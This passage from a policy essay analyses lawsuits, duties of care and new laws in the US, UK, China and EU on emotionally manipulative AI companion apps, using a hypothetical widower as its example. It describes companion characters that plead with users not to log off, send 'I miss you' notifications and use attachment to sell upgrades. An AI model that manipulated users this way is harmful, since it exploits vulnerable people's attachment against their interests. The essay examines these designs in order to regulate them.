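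Because of the settlement, no court decided the main legal question, which was whether features such as endless feeds and frequent notifications are unfair in themselves or harmed the young people who used them. In 2024 the judge had already held that Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post, blocked part of the states' unfairness case. Their deception claims did better. An AI companion company would find it harder to use the Section 230 defence, because its own software writes the character's messages.

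A settlement also binds only the companies that sign it. WDBO reported that the safety measures did not apply to the whole industry, and that Meta soon urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. A company that has accepted costly limits has an interest in its rivals accepting them too, so settlements may create support for legislation.

In March 2026, New Mexico won a jury verdict against Meta. The jury found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act by misleading the public about safety and by engaging in unconscionable practices that took advantage of children's vulnerability and inexperience. It imposed $375 million in civil penalties, and Meta said it would appeal. The state's separate public nuisance claim was left to the judge.

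The second finding matters more for companion apps because it did not depend on a false statement alone. The statute covers anyone whose lack of knowledge, ability, experience or capacity a firm exploits, so the state could in principle use it on behalf of a grieving adult. But the New Mexico case was largely about children's exposure to sexual exploitation, and a jury might be much less troubled by a chatbot character that asks an adult not to leave.

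The day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a young woman's case about addictive design and awarded her $6 million in total. She had started using the platforms as a child and claimed personal injury, so her case is closer to the families' suits than to a consumer claim. But the verdict shows that jurors will blame compulsive use on a product's design, not only on the content people see.

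### What the record proves

None of the cases described here has produced a verdict against a chatbot company; the only verdicts are against social media companies. The states' claims against OpenAI are all allegations, which the company disputes. The families' main results against Character.AI are confidential settlements and one preliminary ruling. Counting allegations and settlements together with judgments makes the record look much stronger than it is.

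| Type of result | Against chatbot companies | Against social media companies |
|---|---|---|
| Allegations not yet decided | Suits by at least 11 states and many individuals against OpenAI, and Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies | Claims that the settling states did not take to judgment |
| Settlements | Garcia's case and related family suits, on undisclosed terms | Meta's agreements with the states, worth up to about $18 billion |
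| Verdicts | None found on emotional design | New Mexico and Los Angeles, both in March 2026 |

Litigation can change products. Character.AI closed its open-ended chats to minors while under legal pressure, and Meta accepted a time limit. Companies can no longer treat emotional design as free of legal risk, since even a weak claim is expensive to defend against when 40 attorneys general are involved.

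No one has yet proved in court that exploiting an adult's attachment is unlawful. The Meta settlement and the New Mexico verdict both centred on children, and judges and jurors readily accept that children need protection from a persuasive product. The recent suits against OpenAI include adults, but mostly as people the company allegedly misled about safety. A state whose case involved neither a child nor a false promise would have only the claims that no court has yet decided against a chatbot company.

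The widower's case has neither. A state could still bring it to test the law, preferably under a statute worded like New Mexico's and with the memory charge as the first claim, because the court could order that charge refunded. The attorney general would need the firm's test results and evidence that grieving customers had paid more or tried to leave. The case would be less dramatic than those filed so far, but a much better test of whether consumer law protects adults from this kind of design.

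## What would a duty of care require, and have such duties worked elsewhere?

A duty of care would require the widower's firm to look for harm before anyone sued, and to keep evidence of what it found. British regulators already enforce similar duties in finance, gambling and online safety, so there is some record of what they require and how much they achieve.

### The Consumer Duty in British finance

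Since July 2023, British financial firms have had to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". The FCA's *Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty* calls this the standard of care that firms should give. Three general rules support it:

- Good faith: a firm must deal honestly, fairly and openly with customers, in line with what they can reasonably expect.
- Foreseeable harm: a firm must avoid causing it through a product's design, terms, marketing, sale or support.
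- Customers' goals: a firm must help customers to pursue their financial objectives.

DLA Piper (2022) notes that a firm acting in good faith can still seek a profit. But the FCA's examples of bad faith include manipulating customers' emotions to create demand for a product, and taking advantage of their vulnerability. If the Duty applied to companion apps, the character's pleading would be hard to defend. The firm could still charge for memory, but the price would have to be reasonable for the benefits the widower gets, and his fear of losing what he has said about his wife would not justify it.

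The Duty also has limits. Under the rules in the FCA's *The Consumer Duty* (2024), acting in good faith does not make a firm a fiduciary, who must put the customer's interests before its own. Scholars who want AI firms to owe users a duty of loyalty are therefore asking for more than the Duty requires. A firm that finds it has caused foreseeable harm must put things right, with compensation where appropriate. This does not apply if the harm came from a risk inherent in the product that the firm reasonably believed the customer understood and accepted. IR Global's *The new FCA Consumer Duty* gives the example of investments, which can lose money even if the firm behaves well.

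A firm that sells AI companions would try to use that exception, arguing that anyone who signs up for an affectionate character accepts the risk of becoming attached. The argument is reasonable for warmth, which customers are paying for, but it fails for the pleading, because a companion can say goodbye without it.

The part of the Duty most useful to the widower requires firms to monitor their customers' outcomes, check whether vulnerable customers do worse than others, and report to their boards at least once a year. The firm whose product he uses has measured only how long people stay. Under a similar duty, it would have to find out whether bereaved or very heavy users were worse off, and a regulator could penalise it for not knowing. Customers cannot sue for a breach of the Duty itself, but they can complain to an ombudsman.

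### Watching for harm in British gambling

Gambling operators have to go further and monitor individual customers. The rulebook of the Gambling Commission, which licenses operators in Great Britain, requires online operators to "identify, act and evaluate", which means spotting customers at risk, intervening, and checking whether the intervention worked.

Fletcher's *Gambling Commission to ban marketing to at-risk customers* lists some of the signs that operators must monitor, including how much customers spend, how their spending changes, how long they gamble, whether they contact the operator, and whether they use tools such as deposit limits. Operators must also consider what makes a customer more vulnerable. The Commission includes sudden changes in a person's life among these factors, so a recent bereavement should count.

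The Gambling Commission accepts that a single behaviour can be a "strong" indicator of harm if it is serious or unusual enough, and that several weaker signs together can be one too. When an operator finds a strong indicator, it must stop marketing to that customer and stop offering them new bonuses. Wiggin explains that automated systems must act in real time or close to it. Staff must review the system's action in each case, and the customer can contest it.

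Operators have often failed to intervene. These three cases came under earlier versions of the rules, and each payment covered failings that affected many customers.

| Operator | Customer's pattern of play | What the operator failed to do | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 888 (2022) | Lost £37,000 in six weeks during the pandemic | Did not contact the customer about it | £9.4 million |
| Entain (2022) | Gambled for long periods overnight and deposited £230,845 over 18 months | Interacted with the customer only once, by online chat | £17 million |
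| William Hill (2023) | Opened an account and spent £23,000 in 20 minutes | Made no checks | £19.2 million |

The Entain customer most resembles the widower, since both used a product heavily for months while the firm had all the data it needed to notice. 888's failings also included a useless deposit cap of £1,300 a month for a health worker it knew earned £1,400 a month.

Operators complain that the rules are vague. Harris Hagan, a gambling law firm, points out that the factors and indicators can combine in millions of ways, while the guidance does not match particular actions to particular signs. An operator can therefore follow the procedure in good faith and still be unsure whether it has done enough. An AI companion firm would face greater uncertainty, because the Commission can at least draw on years of research on gambling losses.

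### Online safety duties in Britain and Australia

Online safety law focuses on how a service is designed. Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, firms must assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content and take steps to reduce that risk. If children are likely to use the service, firms must also protect them from some legal but harmful content, such as bullying and material that promotes eating disorders. In *The Online Safety Act*, Woodhouse (2026) expects the Act to be fully in force by mid-2027.

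Whether the Act covers a chatbot depends on how the chatbot works. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, explains the current position in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025).

| Type of chatbot | Does the Act apply today? |
|---|---|
| Part of a service where users share content with each other | Yes, to the content they share |
| Searches more than one website or database | Yes, to what it finds |
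| Can generate pornographic images, video or audio | Yes, and the provider must check users' ages |
| Talks to one user at a time and does none of these things | No |

The Act can cover only part of a service. Ofcom says a private exchange with a chatbot falls outside the Act's main duties if it involves no searching or sharing. An app that lets users publish their characters may therefore have duties over what they publish, but not over what a character says to one person in private. The widower's companion is entirely outside the Act, as long as it cannot produce pornography.

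Ofcom has applied the pornography rules to an AI companion service. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* describes an investigation into whether Novi kept children away from pornographic material. Novi's character service had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, including between 100,000 and 300,000 in Britain. The investigation does not cover users' emotional attachment to the characters.

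#### Amendments in progress

The gap became a political problem in 2026, when Ofcom opened an investigation into X over sexualised images made with Grok but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* now lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to any internet service that can generate AI content. On 8 December 2026, DCMS opened a consultation on how to use this power (*Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). It closes on 26 January 2027, and the government intends to lay regulations before Parliament later that year. Firms could face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

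Ministers can use the power only against illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI for serious listed offences. Controlling or coercive behaviour is one of those offences, but it requires two people in a personal relationship, and a chatbot is not a person. A chatbot character that begs an adult not to leave would therefore remain outside the Act after the amendments.

A separate power does cover time spent on a service, but only for children. Part 3 of the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 allows ministers to limit how long each day, and at what times, children can use a service or one of its features. When setting these limits, ministers must consider the features that affect how much children use the service. In *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026), Stephenson Harwood expects these powers to lead to closer control of children's conversations with chatbots.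 Britain is also preparing to ban social media for under-16s. A minister quoted in Smith's *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (2026) described the ban's targets as platforms where users interact and post material, which would leave out one-to-one companions.

#### Australia's broader plan

Australia plans a digital duty of care that could protect adults from more than illegal content. In November 2024, the government proposed that firms assess and reduce several kinds of harm, including harm to mental well-being. Under that duty, a firm that makes AI companions would have to consider compulsive use before releasing a character that pleads with users to stay. Whether the duty applies to such firms will depend on which services the legislation covers.

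In the meantime, Australian industry codes have required AI companion providers since March 2026 to keep children out of sexual conversations and conversations that encourage suicide or self-harm. The codes do not cover dependence in adults.

### Have these duties reduced harm?

Britain's online safety duties have had a clearer effect on what firms do than on what children see. Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026) compares surveys from before and after the duties to protect children began in July 2025. Among children with social media profiles, the share who said a service had asked them to prove their age rose from 41% to 51%. Yet 73% of children aged 11 to 17 recalled seeing harmful content in the previous four weeks, compared with 70% before the duties began, and 31% recalled seeing the most harmful types, up from 30%.

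The share of children who had seen something that upset, scared or disturbed them did fall, from 29% to 24%, which Ofcom thinks may reflect a drop in the worst material. But Ofcom's *Report on content harmful to children* (October 2026), which covered the first nine months of the duties, found no significant change in exposure overall. EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026) adds that the measure counts how many children saw harmful content, not how often they saw it. There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether exposure would have risen without the Act.

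The result still weakens the claim that a duty to assess risk will quickly make a product safer. Some of the Act's supporters blame Ofcom for being too cautious. According to Smith, Ofcom told a House of Lords committee that it must consult, gather evidence, respect human rights law and hear from firms before it acts. A regulator for companion apps would have the same obligations, while the apps could change every few weeks.

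In finance, the FCA's March 2025 review of firms' treatment of vulnerable customers found plenty of good practice. But some firms did not monitor these customers' outcomes well enough to act on problems, and some had neglected their needs when designing products. These firms had been subject to the Consumer Duty for well over a year and to specific guidance on vulnerability since 2021. No published evaluation appears to have separated the Duty's effect on vulnerable customers from the effects of other changes in those years.

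Gambling offers better evidence, because researchers have tested individual interventions. Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues worked with Norway's state gambling operator to randomly assign customers in the top 0.5% by spending to get a phone call about their losses, a letter or nothing. Over the next 12 weeks, expected losses fell by 29% in the phone group, 15% in the letter group and 3% in the group that got neither. Most of the difference remained after a year. A well-designed conversation can therefore reduce a customer's losses, at least when the operator is a state monopoly, which has less to lose when customers gamble less.

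General warnings have done worse. Newall and colleagues tested the British industry's "Take Time to Think" message in an online experiment and found no convincing evidence that it reduced gambling. The break reminders that chatbot companies have introduced are more like that message than like a phone call, so they may not work well either.

National figures do not show that Britain's monitoring rules have solved the problem. In the Gambling Commission's survey, 2.5% of adults scored in the highest-risk category in 2023 and 2.7% in 2024, which is not a significant change. Ministers have since added fixed stake limits, which work without anyone identifying who is vulnerable. The maximum stake on an online slot machine became £5 a spin in April 2025, and £2 for those aged 18 to 24 in May.

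### What the example firm would have to do

A duty of care modelled on these rules would begin before release. The widower's firm would have to test how long sessions lasted, whether people stayed after saying they wanted to leave, whether they regretted staying, and whether they slept less or saw less of their friends. It should break the results down by level of use. If the pleading kept people in conversation when they wanted to leave and did not benefit them, the firm would have to remove it.

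The firm would also need to test price changes and shutdowns. It could ask long-term customers how they would react to losing the memory feature before moving it to a more expensive plan, and try out different notice periods before shutting down a character.

After release, the firm would have to monitor how people use the product. It could collect most of the useful signals without analysing what customers say.

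| Signal | Does the firm need the conversation? | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use rises from 40 minutes to three hours and stays there | No | Ask the customer whether he is happy with it, and offer a limit he can set himself |
| He says goodbye repeatedly but keeps talking | Only the goodbyes | End the conversation at the first goodbye |
| He starts to cancel several times and gives up | No | Stop sales offers and keep the character out of the cancellation process |
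| Most of his use is late at night | No | Turn off notifications overnight |
| He mentions his wife's death | Yes | Never use it to sell him anything, and offer details of bereavement support |
| He says he has stopped seeing friends or sleeping | Yes | Offer help from a person |

None of these signals is strong evidence alone. Someone who works nights, for example, will use the app at odd hours. But weaker signs can add up, as under the gambling rule, so a large, lasting rise in use combined with failed attempts to leave would justify intervening.

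At that point, the gambling rules suggest that the firm should first stop pressuring the customer by turning off the "I miss you" notifications and no longer offering him the more expensive plan. It would then ask him about his use. It should cut him off only as a last resort, because the sudden changes to Replika in 2023 distressed users who had become attached to their characters.

Checking whether the intervention worked is harder than in gambling, where a customer who loses less money is nearly always better off. A widower who spends less time with his AI companion may just be lonelier. A better measure is whether he can now stop when he wants to. The firm could learn this from a short survey and from whether he keeps chatting after he says goodbye.

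The firm would report totals to the regulator without naming anyone. Useful figures would include:

- the range of daily use, including the heaviest 1% of users;
- how often people keep talking after a goodbye;
- how many customers start to cancel and give up;
- the results of every experiment on keeping people in the app, including designs the firm rejected;
- how many customers it contacted, and what happened to their use and well-being afterwards.

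The experiments matter most. At present an authority has to suspect that a firm tested its character's pleading before it can demand the results.

### Detecting dependence without reading everything

To know that a customer is grieving or suicidal, a firm usually has to analyse conversations the customer thought were private. Users might confide less if they knew this, and some would lose the only place where they talk about such things. A list of distressed customers would also be valuable to the firm's sales team, advertisers and anyone who bought the company.

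The analysis would often be wrong. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Suppose a detection system finds 90% of such users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 1,350 of the 1,500 such users, along with 9,985 others, so only about one flag in eight would be right. A dedicated companion app would probably have a higher share of attached users, and so a smaller share of wrong flags, but a firm that locked every flagged account would still lock out many people by mistake.

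Data protection law adds another obstacle. In Britain and the EU, a firm generally needs explicit consent or a specific legal exception to use information about a person's mental health. British law has an exception for safeguarding adults at risk, but it covers people who cannot protect themselves, so a grieving man who runs his own life probably does not qualify. The firm could ask for his consent, but a box he ticked at sign-up would be poor evidence that he understood what he was agreeing to.

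The simplest way to reduce the conflict is to remove the most harmful designs for everyone, much as the slot machine limit applies to every player. Where detection is still necessary, the firm can start with session times and cancellation records, then ask the customer about his use before it analyses anything he has said. Session times are personal too, but they reveal much less than his conversations about his wife.

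Software can also examine conversations without a person reading them, as when OpenAI's researchers used it to label signs of dependence in millions of ChatGPT conversations. For some purposes, the analysis could run on the customer's phone and send the firm nothing. These methods keep employees from prying, but the firm could still act on the results, so the law would also have to ban using those results for sales, advertising or training the character to be more persuasive.

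A duty aimed at dependence could rely mostly on usage records and safer defaults. Usage records may not reveal suicide risk, because a customer who is planning to kill himself may use the app no more than usual, and the only warning may be something he tells the character. A firm that never analysed conversations would protect his privacy but miss that warning.

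## What do the new laws on AI companions add?

The first American laws on AI companions deal with users who tell the character that they want to die, a danger that may not show up in usage records. Later laws and proposals target designs that encourage dependence, but most of those provisions protect only children. China's rules and the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act (DFA) offer the most to an adult like the widower.

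### State laws in the United States

New York's companion law took effect in November 2025. An operator must have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. It must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours while it continues. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

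California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. It also requires a suicide protocol, but operators must disclose that a chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take measures against sexually explicit content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue without waiting for an official to act, and can recover their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

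Neither law would help the widower much. In New York he would get his second reminder at about the time he finished his usual three hours. In California a firm that is open about the AI would not have to remind him. Neither law restricts the pleading, the notifications or the memory charge. An early version of SB 243 would have made operators take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use, but legislators removed that duty before passing the bill.

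Several states went further in 2026. Connecticut's SB 5 puts rules on companions inside a wider law on AI and online safety, which the state's attorney general enforces. Oregon's SB 1546 lets users sue for $1,000 per violation, as California does. Washington's HB 2225, which applies from January 2027, has the most direct rules on emotional design. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop companions from using manipulative techniques on minors, including:

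- simulating distress, loneliness or guilt when the user wants to end the conversation;
- prompting the user to come back for emotional support;
- giving excessive praise to foster attachment;
- asking for purchases that the chatbot presents as necessary to keep the relationship going.

If the widower were 17, this list would cover the pleading and the "I miss you" notifications, and arguably the memory charge too. Washington treats a violation as a breach of its general consumer protection statute, so both the attorney general and injured consumers can sue. The legislature described these designs precisely enough to ban them, but it banned them only for children.

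These laws also have to define a companion. New York's definition covers systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. California's covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, which could include ChatGPT. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concludes that separating companions from chatbots that people happen to use for company is not meaningful as policy, because the risks come from the underlying technology and design features. The survey evidence on how people use chatbots also supports this conclusion.

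### Federal bills and the attempt to override the states

Of the many bills in Congress on chatbots and children, the GUARD Act, which would require age verification and disclosures, appears to be the furthest along. According to the U.S. Senate's *To require artificial intelligence chatbots to implement age verification measures* (2026), Senator Grassley reported the bill to the full Senate on 11 May 2026 with its original text replaced. The original version would have barred minors from AI companions.

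The other bills rely more on parents or on product design. eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls* describes a bipartisan proposal that would make providers require a family account for any user they know is under 13. The article also mentions a separate Senate bill restricting chatbots for children, presumably the GUARD Act, that cleared its committee 22 to 0. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) would require safety by design, parental settings and independent audits, and ban advertising targeted at children.

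Two bills come closer to addressing emotional dependence. Senator Markey introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act in March 2026. According to congress.wiki's *Youth AI Privacy Act*, it would stop providers from using features designed to create compulsive use when they know the user is under 18, and the FTC, state attorneys general and parents could all enforce it. The bill's text (U.S. Congress) includes findings that advertisers could insert promotions into a chatbot's answers, where minors would struggle to recognise them, and that safeguards weaken in long conversations. In July, two House Democrats proposed requiring developers to regularly assess the risk that their products foster emotional dependence (Whitford, 2026). That would be close to a duty of care, though the bill's ban on harmful design features covers only minors.

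The White House and some members of Congress have tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and telling officials to draft legislation to displace them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and as of early December 2026 Congress appears to have passed no law that does.

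The order directed the drafters not to propose overriding state child safety laws. A federal law with that exemption would probably leave Washington's ban on manipulating minors in place, but it might remove New York's reminders for adults. State consumer protection statutes that do not mention AI would probably be safer from being overridden, so they may matter more to the widower than any companion law.

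### China's rules on human-like services

China's rules for adults go further than any American state's. On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies published the final version of their interim measures on human-like interactive AI services, and the measures took effect on 15 July. They cover services that simulate human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction.

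Providers may not design their products to replace people's social lives or induce dependence. They must remind users to watch their time after two hours of continuous use, give them an easy way to leave, and not obstruct them when they try. For minors, the measures ban virtual relatives and virtual partners.

The rule against obstructing a user's exit fits the widower's complaint better than anything in American law. A regulator would not have to classify him as vulnerable, connect the character's pleading to a purchase or prove that he was harmed. It would still have to decide whether begging him to stay "obstructs" his exit when he can close the app at any moment. The ban on designing for dependence would be harder to apply, because the app's maker could say that its goal was to comfort people and that dependence was a side effect.

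The December 2025 draft also directed providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and to intervene in extreme cases. Like any duty to detect distress, this raises a privacy problem, which is worse here because the measures also forbid content that endangers national security. A provider that monitors conversations for signs of dependence will also be monitoring them for political content. The measures give users no right to sue, and it is too early to know whether the agencies will apply the exit rule to companions that simply plead with users to stay.

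### The EU KIDS Act

On 17 September 2026 the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which covers social media, games, chatbots and other services that children use. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

Article 14 contains the main rules for chatbots. It applies the same duties to AI companions and general conversational chatbots if minors can access them (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Providers must avoid features and behaviour that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They must assess risks before release and keep monitoring them afterwards. Social networks and games may not switch on a built-in chatbot automatically, display it prominently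 or encourage minors to use it.

Covering general chatbots makes sense given how children use them. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports on a YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. About 40% of the 11- and 12-year-olds used general-purpose AI at least weekly, while parents' answers suggested 26%. Of the children that age who used AI, 14% said they confided in it. The Commission has proposed a minimum age for social media but has taken a different approach to chatbots, so protecting children who use chatbots will depend more on design rules.

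In June 2026 the British government announced a narrower measure, a ban on "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s. McStay (2026), in *Intimate Functionality*, objects that teenagers mostly turn to ChatGPT, and treat it as a confidant rather than a romantic partner. This is a good objection if the aim is to prevent dependence, because a child can rely heavily on a chatbot without any romantic element.

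#### Where attachment becomes dependence

To apply the phrase "likely to create emotional dependencies", a provider has to predict a harm that may take months to appear. Roeingh gives the example of a companion that remembers that a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed the child and promises always to be there. Each message looks harmless on its own, so a provider that tests only individual replies would find nothing wrong, but together the messages may teach the child to rely on the companion at the expense of other people.

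The draft does not ban emotional engagement, so providers must decide how much is too much. According to Roeingh, the grey area begins when regular use becomes reliance, for example because the bot acts hurt at a goodbye, claims that nobody could replace it, or comes between the child and other people. A 10-year-old and a 17-year-old may also react differently to the same design. It is also unclear what counts as simulating a relationship, since a consistently empathetic and agreeable chatbot can feel like a friend without calling itself one.

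Published research would help a provider only a little. The Oxford trial of warm and cold chatbots shows that a company could measure signs of dependence over four weeks, but it enrolled adults. The effect was also strongest at a moderate level of warmth, so a provider could not assume that making a chatbot slightly less warm would make it safer. Washington's list of specific techniques is easier to follow, but a firm can invent a technique that is not on the list.

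Roeingh also sees a gap in Article 14 because it does not expressly address training, which can produce agreeable and human-like behaviour. This gap may be smaller than it looks, because the duty covers how the system behaves. A provider whose model pleads because of its training would be as responsible as one that instructed its model to plead, and would have to find its own way to remove the behaviour.

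An exemption for micro and small enterprises worries me less for chatbots run by large firms than for dedicated companions.

Such enterprises, which probably include many makers of companion apps, would not have to monitor risks after release, even though monitoring is the duty best suited to a harm that builds up slowly.

The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) supports the single framework for companions and chatbots but calls for clearly defined, independently verified protections. Independent checks would matter most for the assessment before release, because a firm judging its own product has an interest in concluding that users are attached but not dependent.

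#### Memory as a risk and a safeguard

Article 14 would also stop chatbots, by default, from reusing what a minor said in earlier conversations. According to the proposal's recitals, persistent memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. A companion that remembers a child's recurring fear or yesterday's argument also seems more like someone who knows the child.

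But if a child mentions suicidal thoughts one evening, a chatbot with no memory may miss the significance of what the child says the next day. The proposal therefore makes an exception where reusing information is necessary for safety. To use that exception, a provider has to keep some record of past conversations and decide which parts matter, so the rule limits what the chatbot can use more than what the provider stores.

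The Oxford trial offers little evidence that memory creates dependence. The privacy argument for the limit is stronger, because children cannot easily judge the consequences of letting a company keep years of their private conversations.

None of this protects the widower directly. If minors can use his app, the firm might remove the pleading for everyone because that is simpler, or keep it in a separate version for adults.

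### The Digital Fairness Act

The DFA would cover adults as well. It would carry over the existing tests for misleading, aggressive and otherwise unfair practices, and add a chapter on digital fairness. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the DFA and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

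#### Lost time becomes a commercial decision

The change that would help the widower most is the definition in Article 3(3), which, as Sibony and colleagues explain, would make clear that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. Under the present directive, this is the weakest point in the case against the companion's pleading. Once it was settled, an authority could rely on the farewell experiments.

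*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the Commission's impact assessment estimates the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer detriment a year, including the value of lost time. The Commission's explanatory memorandum also mentions risks to mental and physical well-being alongside economic interests. But the new rules apply only to commercial practices, so distress alone would still not be enough to trigger them.

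#### Manipulative interfaces

Article 10 would ban any trader from designing or operating an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Unlike the similar ban in the Digital Services Act, it would cover private companion apps. The Digital Services Act defines an interface as any software, including apps. If courts follow that definition, a firm would have a weak argument that a character's words are content and not part of the interface.

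An annex to the European Commission's proposal would ban some designs in all circumstances. According to an Italian account of a leaked draft, the ten entries included constantly pressuring consumers to change a choice they have already made and sending misleading notifications that suggest someone has contacted them. Domínguez de Olazábal lists fake notifications and repeated attempts to reverse a decision among those in the published version.

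Both entries could apply to the widower's app, though neither seems to have been written with chatbots in mind. When he decides to log off, the character presses him to reconsider. One plea is hardly constant pressure, but a plea every evening might be, depending on whether a court treats each evening as a new decision. The notification entry fits less well, because he knows the character is software and no person has written to him. It would fit an app whose characters pass for real people.

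#### An off switch for addictive features

According to a news report, Article 17 of the European Commission's proposal would require services to let users disable addictive features, meaning those that firms design to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably foresee having that effect. The foreseeability test would make it harder for a firm to avoid the rule by blaming its language model.

The article does cover emotional design. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that it lists "certain AI interactions" alongside autoplay, endless scrolling and engagement streaks. 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese summary of press reports on the leaked draft, describes these as AI systems that use simulated relationships to prolong interaction. The widower's pleading character is a clear example, so the firm would have to let him turn the pleading off. Article 17 would not require the firm to stop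 the character from pleading with other users.

A switch could help people who are annoyed by the pleading by letting them end it for good. It would help the most dependent users least, because someone attached to a character may not want it to seem indifferent. It is also unclear what the switch would turn off if the feature were the character's general warmth.

The Commission considered making firms turn off such features by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, criticises the Commission for rejecting this partly to avoid disrupting business models and consumers' experience. She points out that 58% of consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. That figure is weak evidence of what the wider public wants, since it leaves out everyone who opposed action. Her more serious concern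 is that a firm might use the switch as a defence to a claim of manipulation. The ban in Article 10 is separate, so a switch should not excuse pleading that breaks it, but the final text should make this explicit.

The technology think tank ITIF (2026) objects to the whole category, arguing that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that the Commission cites no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and that a test of "excessive" use might cover books and television. ITIF is right that nobody can diagnose addiction to a chatbot and that "excessive" is vague. But a rule can respond to compulsive use without a diagnosis. An off switch is a mild remedy that does not need proof of illness, though a ban on warm chatbots would need much better evidence.

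#### Advertising, pricing and penalties

The proposal restricts personalised advertising less than the Commission's own preferred option. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's impact assessment preferred a ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities in general. Article 12 bans profile-based targeting only when the trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor or when the targeting draws on sensitive data such as health information. An advertisement that drew on the widower's depression would probably break that rule, but one that drew only on his recent bereavement might not, although the general ban on unfair practices could still apply.

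Article 13 would restrict personalised prices that are likely to harm minors or vulnerable consumers, which would matter if the firm charged more to customers who had confided more. It would not affect a memory plan that costs everyone the same, so the case against that charge would rest on the rules carried over from the current directive.

Any breach of the new chapter would automatically count as unfair. If an authority proved that a firm had not provided the required off switch, for example, it would not also have to show that the omission changed anyone's behaviour. The Commission could itself add designs to the blacklist, which would help it keep up with new forms of emotional pleading.

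The Commission could also investigate the most widespread cases and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. In coordinated national cases, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, or at least €2 million if turnover figures were unavailable. These fines would matter more to OpenAI than to a small companion firm. The market estimates that Claypool cites imply an average turnover of roughly $360,000 per companion product in 2025. For a firm with one average product, a 6% fine would be about $21,000, and an order to change the product's design would matter more than the fine.

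The Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on the proposal, and the new rules would apply 12 months after the regulation entered into force. If they pass unchanged, the widower's case would look like this:

| Design in the example | Washington, if he were under 18 | China | DFA as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory moved to a dearer plan | Arguable, if the app presents paying as necessary to keep the relationship | Weak | Strong, under the rules carried over from the UCPD |
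| Pleading at log-off | Strong | Strong, if pleading counts as obstructing his exit | Strong, because continued use would be a transactional decision |
| "I miss you" notifications | Strong | Arguable | Arguable, and he could probably turn them off |
| Constant warmth | Arguable, if it amounts to excessive praise | Weak, unless the firm designed it to create dependence | Weak |

The laws also differ in whom they protect and who can act on a breach.

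| Law | Main requirements | Who gets the protection | Enforcement or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | Suicide protocol and reminders that the companion is not human | All users | Attorney general |
| California's SB 243 | Suicide protocol, disclosure where users might be misled, and break reminders for minors | All users, with more for minors | Injured users can sue |
| Washington's HB 2225 | Disclosure, suicide protocol and a ban on manipulative techniques | All users, but the ban covers only minors | Attorney general and injured users, from January 2027 |
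| China's interim measures | Time reminders, free exit and no designing for dependence | All users, with more for minors | Government agencies |
| EU KIDS Act | No simulated relationships likely to create dependence, and limits on memory | Minors | Proposal |
| DFA | No manipulative interfaces, and an off switch for addictive features | All consumers | Proposal, with enforcement by national authorities and the Commission |

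### Do disclosures and break reminders work?

Legislators have relied most on requiring providers to tell users that they are talking to AI. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is already obvious. The Act does not require them to repeat the message. It separately requires notice of emotion recognition, but only where a system infers feelings from biometric data such as a face or voice. An app that works out the widower's mood from what he writes does not have to give this notice.

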